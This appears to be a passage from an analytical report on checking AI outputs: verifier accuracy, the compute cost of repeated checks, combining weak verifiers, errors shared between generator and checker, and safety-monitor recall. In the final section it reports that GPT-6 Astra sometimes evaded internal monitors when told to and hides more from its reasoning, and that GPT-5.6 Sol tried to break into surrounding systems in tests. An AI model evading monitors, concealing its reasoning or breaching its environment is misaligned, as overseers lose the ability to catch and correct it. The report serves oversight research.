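Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied how problem difficulty and the abilities of the generator and checker affect checking. They collected 4,444 problems in mathematics, college-level knowledge and logical reasoning, all with known answers. Fifteen models, from 2 billion parameters up to OpenAI's GPT-4o, each wrote 64 answers to every problem. Each model then checked a sample of answers from all fifteen, writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

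Checkers rejected more correct answers when the problems were harder. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so when their own solution was wrong, they rejected a correct one. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongly rejected answers involved a mistake in the checker's own solution. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the checkers caught.

How often a checker caught wrong answers depended heavily on which model had written them. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while strong ones tend to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and reason consistently from there.

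Some of this drop may have other causes. The two Qwen models come from the same developer and may share mistakes. Zhou and colleagues also compared generators only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, and those problems may be more likely to have wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a strong generator's correct answer counts as an error, and a checker that rightly accepts it appears to have missed an error. But the trend held for nearly all the checkers, including those from other developers.

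Taken at face value, the two rates mean that the checker misses 32% of the weak generator's errors and 83% of the strong one's. The strong generator would have to make at least 61% fewer errors than the weak one (1 − 0.32/0.83) for fewer to go undetected. A provider that upgrades its generator but keeps the old checker could therefore end up with more undetected errors, even if the new model makes fewer errors.

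A more capable checker helps on some problems more than others. Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, checkers' accuracy rose steadily with their ability to solve such problems. On hard problems it hardly rose, and in mathematics it levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The study also compared GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as filters for mathematics answers. GPT-4o's advantage mattered less with stronger generators, because neither checker caught many of their errors. With strong generators, filtering raised the share of right answers by at most about 10 percentage points. These results favour the view that checkers must improve as generators do, but they also suggest that a provider can't count on a larger checker to catch a better generator's errors.

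The mathematics results are a better guide to checking agents than to checking chatbot answers. When an agent deletes the wrong folder, that is a mistake, like a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and a more capable agent may make such mistakes in ways that look more reasonable. A chatbot's recipe for a weapon, however, is usually a competent answer to a request the generator should have refused. A stronger generator may write the recipe more clearly, which would make it easier to recognise.

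Zhou and colleagues also used general-purpose models with written instructions as checkers, not models trained for the task. Anthropic's trained checkers, which are smaller than the generators they check, suggest that training can largely make up for a checker's smaller size, at least when the danger is narrow.

### What repeated checks cost

Instead of using a larger checker, a provider can run a small one several times. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked when this is worth the compute. They compared two ways of getting a right answer from the same model. In the first, the model writes many answers and the most common one wins. In the second, it writes fewer answers, checks each several times in writing, and the answer with the best average score wins. If the model writes S answers and checks each V times, the cost is proportional to

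C = S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check relative to an answer. With λ = 2 and 32 checks per answer, each answer costs 65 units instead of 1, so four checked answers cost as much as 260 unchecked ones.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school competition problems, checking needed a quarter as many answers as voting to reach the same score. Earlier researchers had concluded from such comparisons that checking was efficient. But when Singhi and colleagues included the compute for the checks, checking needed 8 times as much compute as voting to match it and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%. On harder competition problems, checking nearly doubled voting's best score but used 256 times the compute.

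As the compute budget C grew, the best number of answers rose in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of checks per answer in proportion to C^0.39. With ten times the compute, a provider should generate about 3.7 times as many answers and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

Voting can't replace a safety checker. If a generator gives the same answer to a dangerous request ten times, that agreement is no evidence that the answer is safe. Comparing checkers with voting therefore tells us little about whether safety checks are worth the compute. Two more relevant results are that a model trained to check needed up to 16 times less compute than an untrained one for the same performance, and that repeated checks helped most on the hardest problems. Both fit a cascade in which a trained second stage uses a lot of compute on a few cases.

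### Combining weak checkers

A provider can also combine different weak checkers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, a system that does this without needing many labelled examples.

Weighting the checkers by their accuracy matters because they differ so much. Suppose that half of all answers are wrong, and that one checker judges 90% of answers correctly while two others judge 60% correctly. The good checker flags an answer and the other two clear it. A majority vote would clear the answer too. But if the checkers' errors are independent, the odds that the answer is wrong are

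(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4 to 1,

or 80%, so the provider should trust the good checker over the other two.

The difficulty is to find out how accurate each checker is when few answers have labels. Weaver estimates this from how often the checkers agree with one another. For any two checkers i and j,

P(i and j both accept) = P(i accepts | right)·P(j accepts | right)·P(right) + P(i accepts | wrong)·P(j accepts | wrong)·P(wrong).

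Weaver gets the left side by counting. A small labelled sample, about 1% of the data, gives the share of right answers. The remaining unknowns are the checkers' accuracies, which Weaver can solve for approximately with enough pairs of checkers.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Their method, Weaver, then chose one answer per question using 33 checkers of up to 72 billion parameters.

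| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Best-ranked single checker | 72.7% |
| Unweighted average of ten top-ranked checkers | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect checker | 91.9% |

The unweighted average did worse than the best-ranked checker alone, but Weaver closed most of the gap to a perfect checker and slightly beat OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that scored 86.7% with a single answer.

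Running 33 checkers on 100 answers takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy while cutting the compute for checking by 99.97%, and the total compute, including generating the answers, by 97.3%. They tested the small model on held-out questions from the same datasets it was trained on, so it may do worse on unfamiliar material, as small checkers often do.

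A safety checker also has a harder task than Weaver. Weaver only has to rank one right answer above the wrong ones, and it has 100 answers to choose from. A safety checker usually sees a single answer and has to decide whether it is acceptable.

### When the generator and checker share errors

Weaver's equation assumes that checkers' verdicts are independent of one another, given whether the answer is right. If two checkers make the same mistakes, they agree more often than their accuracy justifies, and Weaver overrates them both. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding checkers brought diminishing gains, partly because checkers share biases on hard examples.

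Shared mistakes are more dangerous between a generator and its checker, because the checker then approves the generator's errors. Researchers can measure the overlap between two models as

k = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of cases on which the models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share that would result from independent errors. If both models are right 90% of the time, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of cases, k is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of cases, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. A checker that accepted exactly the mistakes it would have made itself would miss 55% of the generator's errors instead of 10%.

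Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for the models' probabilities and count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They then had nine models judge 39 other models' answers to 8,707 exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve high scores and also resemble capable judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

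The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 accepted 71% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 67% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, even though the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 51% right compared with 41% for the small Qwen model.

Using a checker from another developer may become a less effective remedy as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, where a faulty answer key would also make capable models seem to share errors. If the trend is real, providers will find it harder to get an independent check just as generators' mistakes become harder to notice.

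Lu and colleagues also found that checking helped least when a model checked its own answers and most when the checker came from another model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, and slightly less likely to accept them from unrelated models. But this tendency may not fully explain the small gains from self-checking. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already rechecked their work while writing 96% and 73% of their answers, respectively, which left few errors for the same model to find in a second check.

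A model can judge the same action more leniently when it is presented as the model's own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code changes and tool actions, either in a fresh conversation or as a follow-up in the conversation where the model had produced them. Few other studies of this effect include safety judgments. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure code change when they rated it as a follow-up. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and 0 as a follow-up.

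Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on the bias, and giving it more room to reason didn't reliably reduce it. The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and weak or absent when Khullar and colleagues inserted an action from another source. A developer who tests a self-checking agent on a fixed set of examples may therefore never notice the problem. The service can easily fix it by showing the action to the checker in a new conversation. Auto mode also withholds the agent's explanations from its checker.

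Safety checkers and generators can share blind spots even when they come from different developers. Karne (2026) tested seven checkers in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. All seven did worse on harmful requests that the generator answered than on those it refused, and combining checkers helped little.

Measured recall can overstate how much protection a checker adds. Suppose a generator refuses 90 of 100 dangerous requests, and the checker catches 95% of those 90 but only half of the other ten. Its recall on all 100 requests is 90.5%, but the protection it adds depends on its recall on the ten that the generator would answer, which is 50%, so five get through.

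### Improving the generator or the checker

Let g be the share of cases in which the generator makes a dangerous error, and r the checker's recall on those errors. The share of cases in which a dangerous error gets through is

d = g(1 − r).

If the generator produces unsafe outputs in 2% of cases and the checker catches 80% of them, then unsafe outputs reach users in 0.4% of cases, or 40 in 10,000. The provider can reduce this rate by improving either model.

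| | Generator's errors | Checker's recall | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Generator makes half as many errors | 1% | 80% | 0.2% |
| Checker misses half as many | 2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| Both | 1% | 90% | 0.1% |

Raising the checker's recall from 80% to 90% halves the share of errors it misses, which has the same effect as halving the generator's errors. Halving that share again takes only five more points of recall, from 90% to 95%, though these are usually harder to gain.

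Since the first two improvements are equally effective, the provider should buy the cheaper one. Suppose the provider replaces its generator every six months, and the extra training that halves the generator's errors costs $3 million each time. A checker with 90% recall costs an additional 0.2 cents per check. At 100 million checks a month, the better checker would add $200,000 a month, or $1.2 million over six months, so the provider should choose the checker. At a billion checks a month, it would add $12 million over six months, so the provider should train the generator instead.

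A cascade can reverse this decision. If the first stage escalates only 5% of the billion cases, including nearly all of the dangerous ones, the better checker costs $600,000 over six months and is again the cheaper improvement. A company that rents its generator through an API usually can't retrain it to the same extent, so a better checker may be its only choice.

The formula is less reliable when a change to one model affects the other's results. Suppose the generator makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, and the checker catches 160 and misses 40. If training removes 100 of the errors that the checker would have caught, the same 40 still reach users. The generator's error rate has halved, but the checker's recall has fallen from 80% to 60%. The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that generators stop making obvious errors first as they improve, so a provider should measure recall again after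 each change to the generator.

Lowering the checker's threshold also causes more false alarms, while training the generator to be more careful can make it refuse more harmless requests. A provider that compares the two improvements only by the cost of computation would overlook these side effects.

### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has spent money on both the generator and its checkers for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak attempts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share it doesn't refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of 4.8. OpenAI's cybersecurity monitors for GPT-5.6 had a recall of 80.6% on a different test. For illustration, they would have needed a recall of about 96% to cut missed cases by the same factor.

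OpenAI relies partly on a monitor to guard against Astra exceeding its instructions. The monitor covers all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives no figure for the monitor's "significant compute cost", though safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute in some earlier launches.

When its classifiers suspect an unauthorised action, the monitor stops the task automatically. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may then be able to review the action before the agent continues, but a task that runs through the API stops without that option. OpenAI warns that the system will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and work that doesn't seem related to cybersecurity. Inside the company, a similar monitor alerts staff who can stop the work.

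OpenAI regards the model's own training as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer, and hopes future models will never trigger the monitor. Its reports on Astra suggest it might not want to depend on monitoring, because Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in the reasoning, and stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Still, a larger checker is of limited use if the generator's reasoning no longer contains evidence of misbehavior.

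Lower monitorability also makes it harder to tell how much safer the generator has become. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the share of cases a checker correctly flags is g·r, which falls if either the generator misbehaves less (lower g) or the checker catches less of the misbehaviour (lower r). Suppose Sol made dangerous errors in 2% of cases and the checker caught 80% of them, so that it flagged 1.6% of cases and missed errors in 0.4%. A flag rate of 0.8% for Astra could mean that g had fallen to 1% with r unchanged, so that errors got through in 0.2% of cases, or that r had fallen to 40% with g unchanged, so that they got through in 1.2%, three times the rate for Sol.

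OpenAI has better evidence from tests that record what the model did, whether or not a checker noticed. In one, researchers gave the models extremely hard security tasks and watched whether they tried to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none. So Astra's behaviour probably did improve, though OpenAI has since added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.
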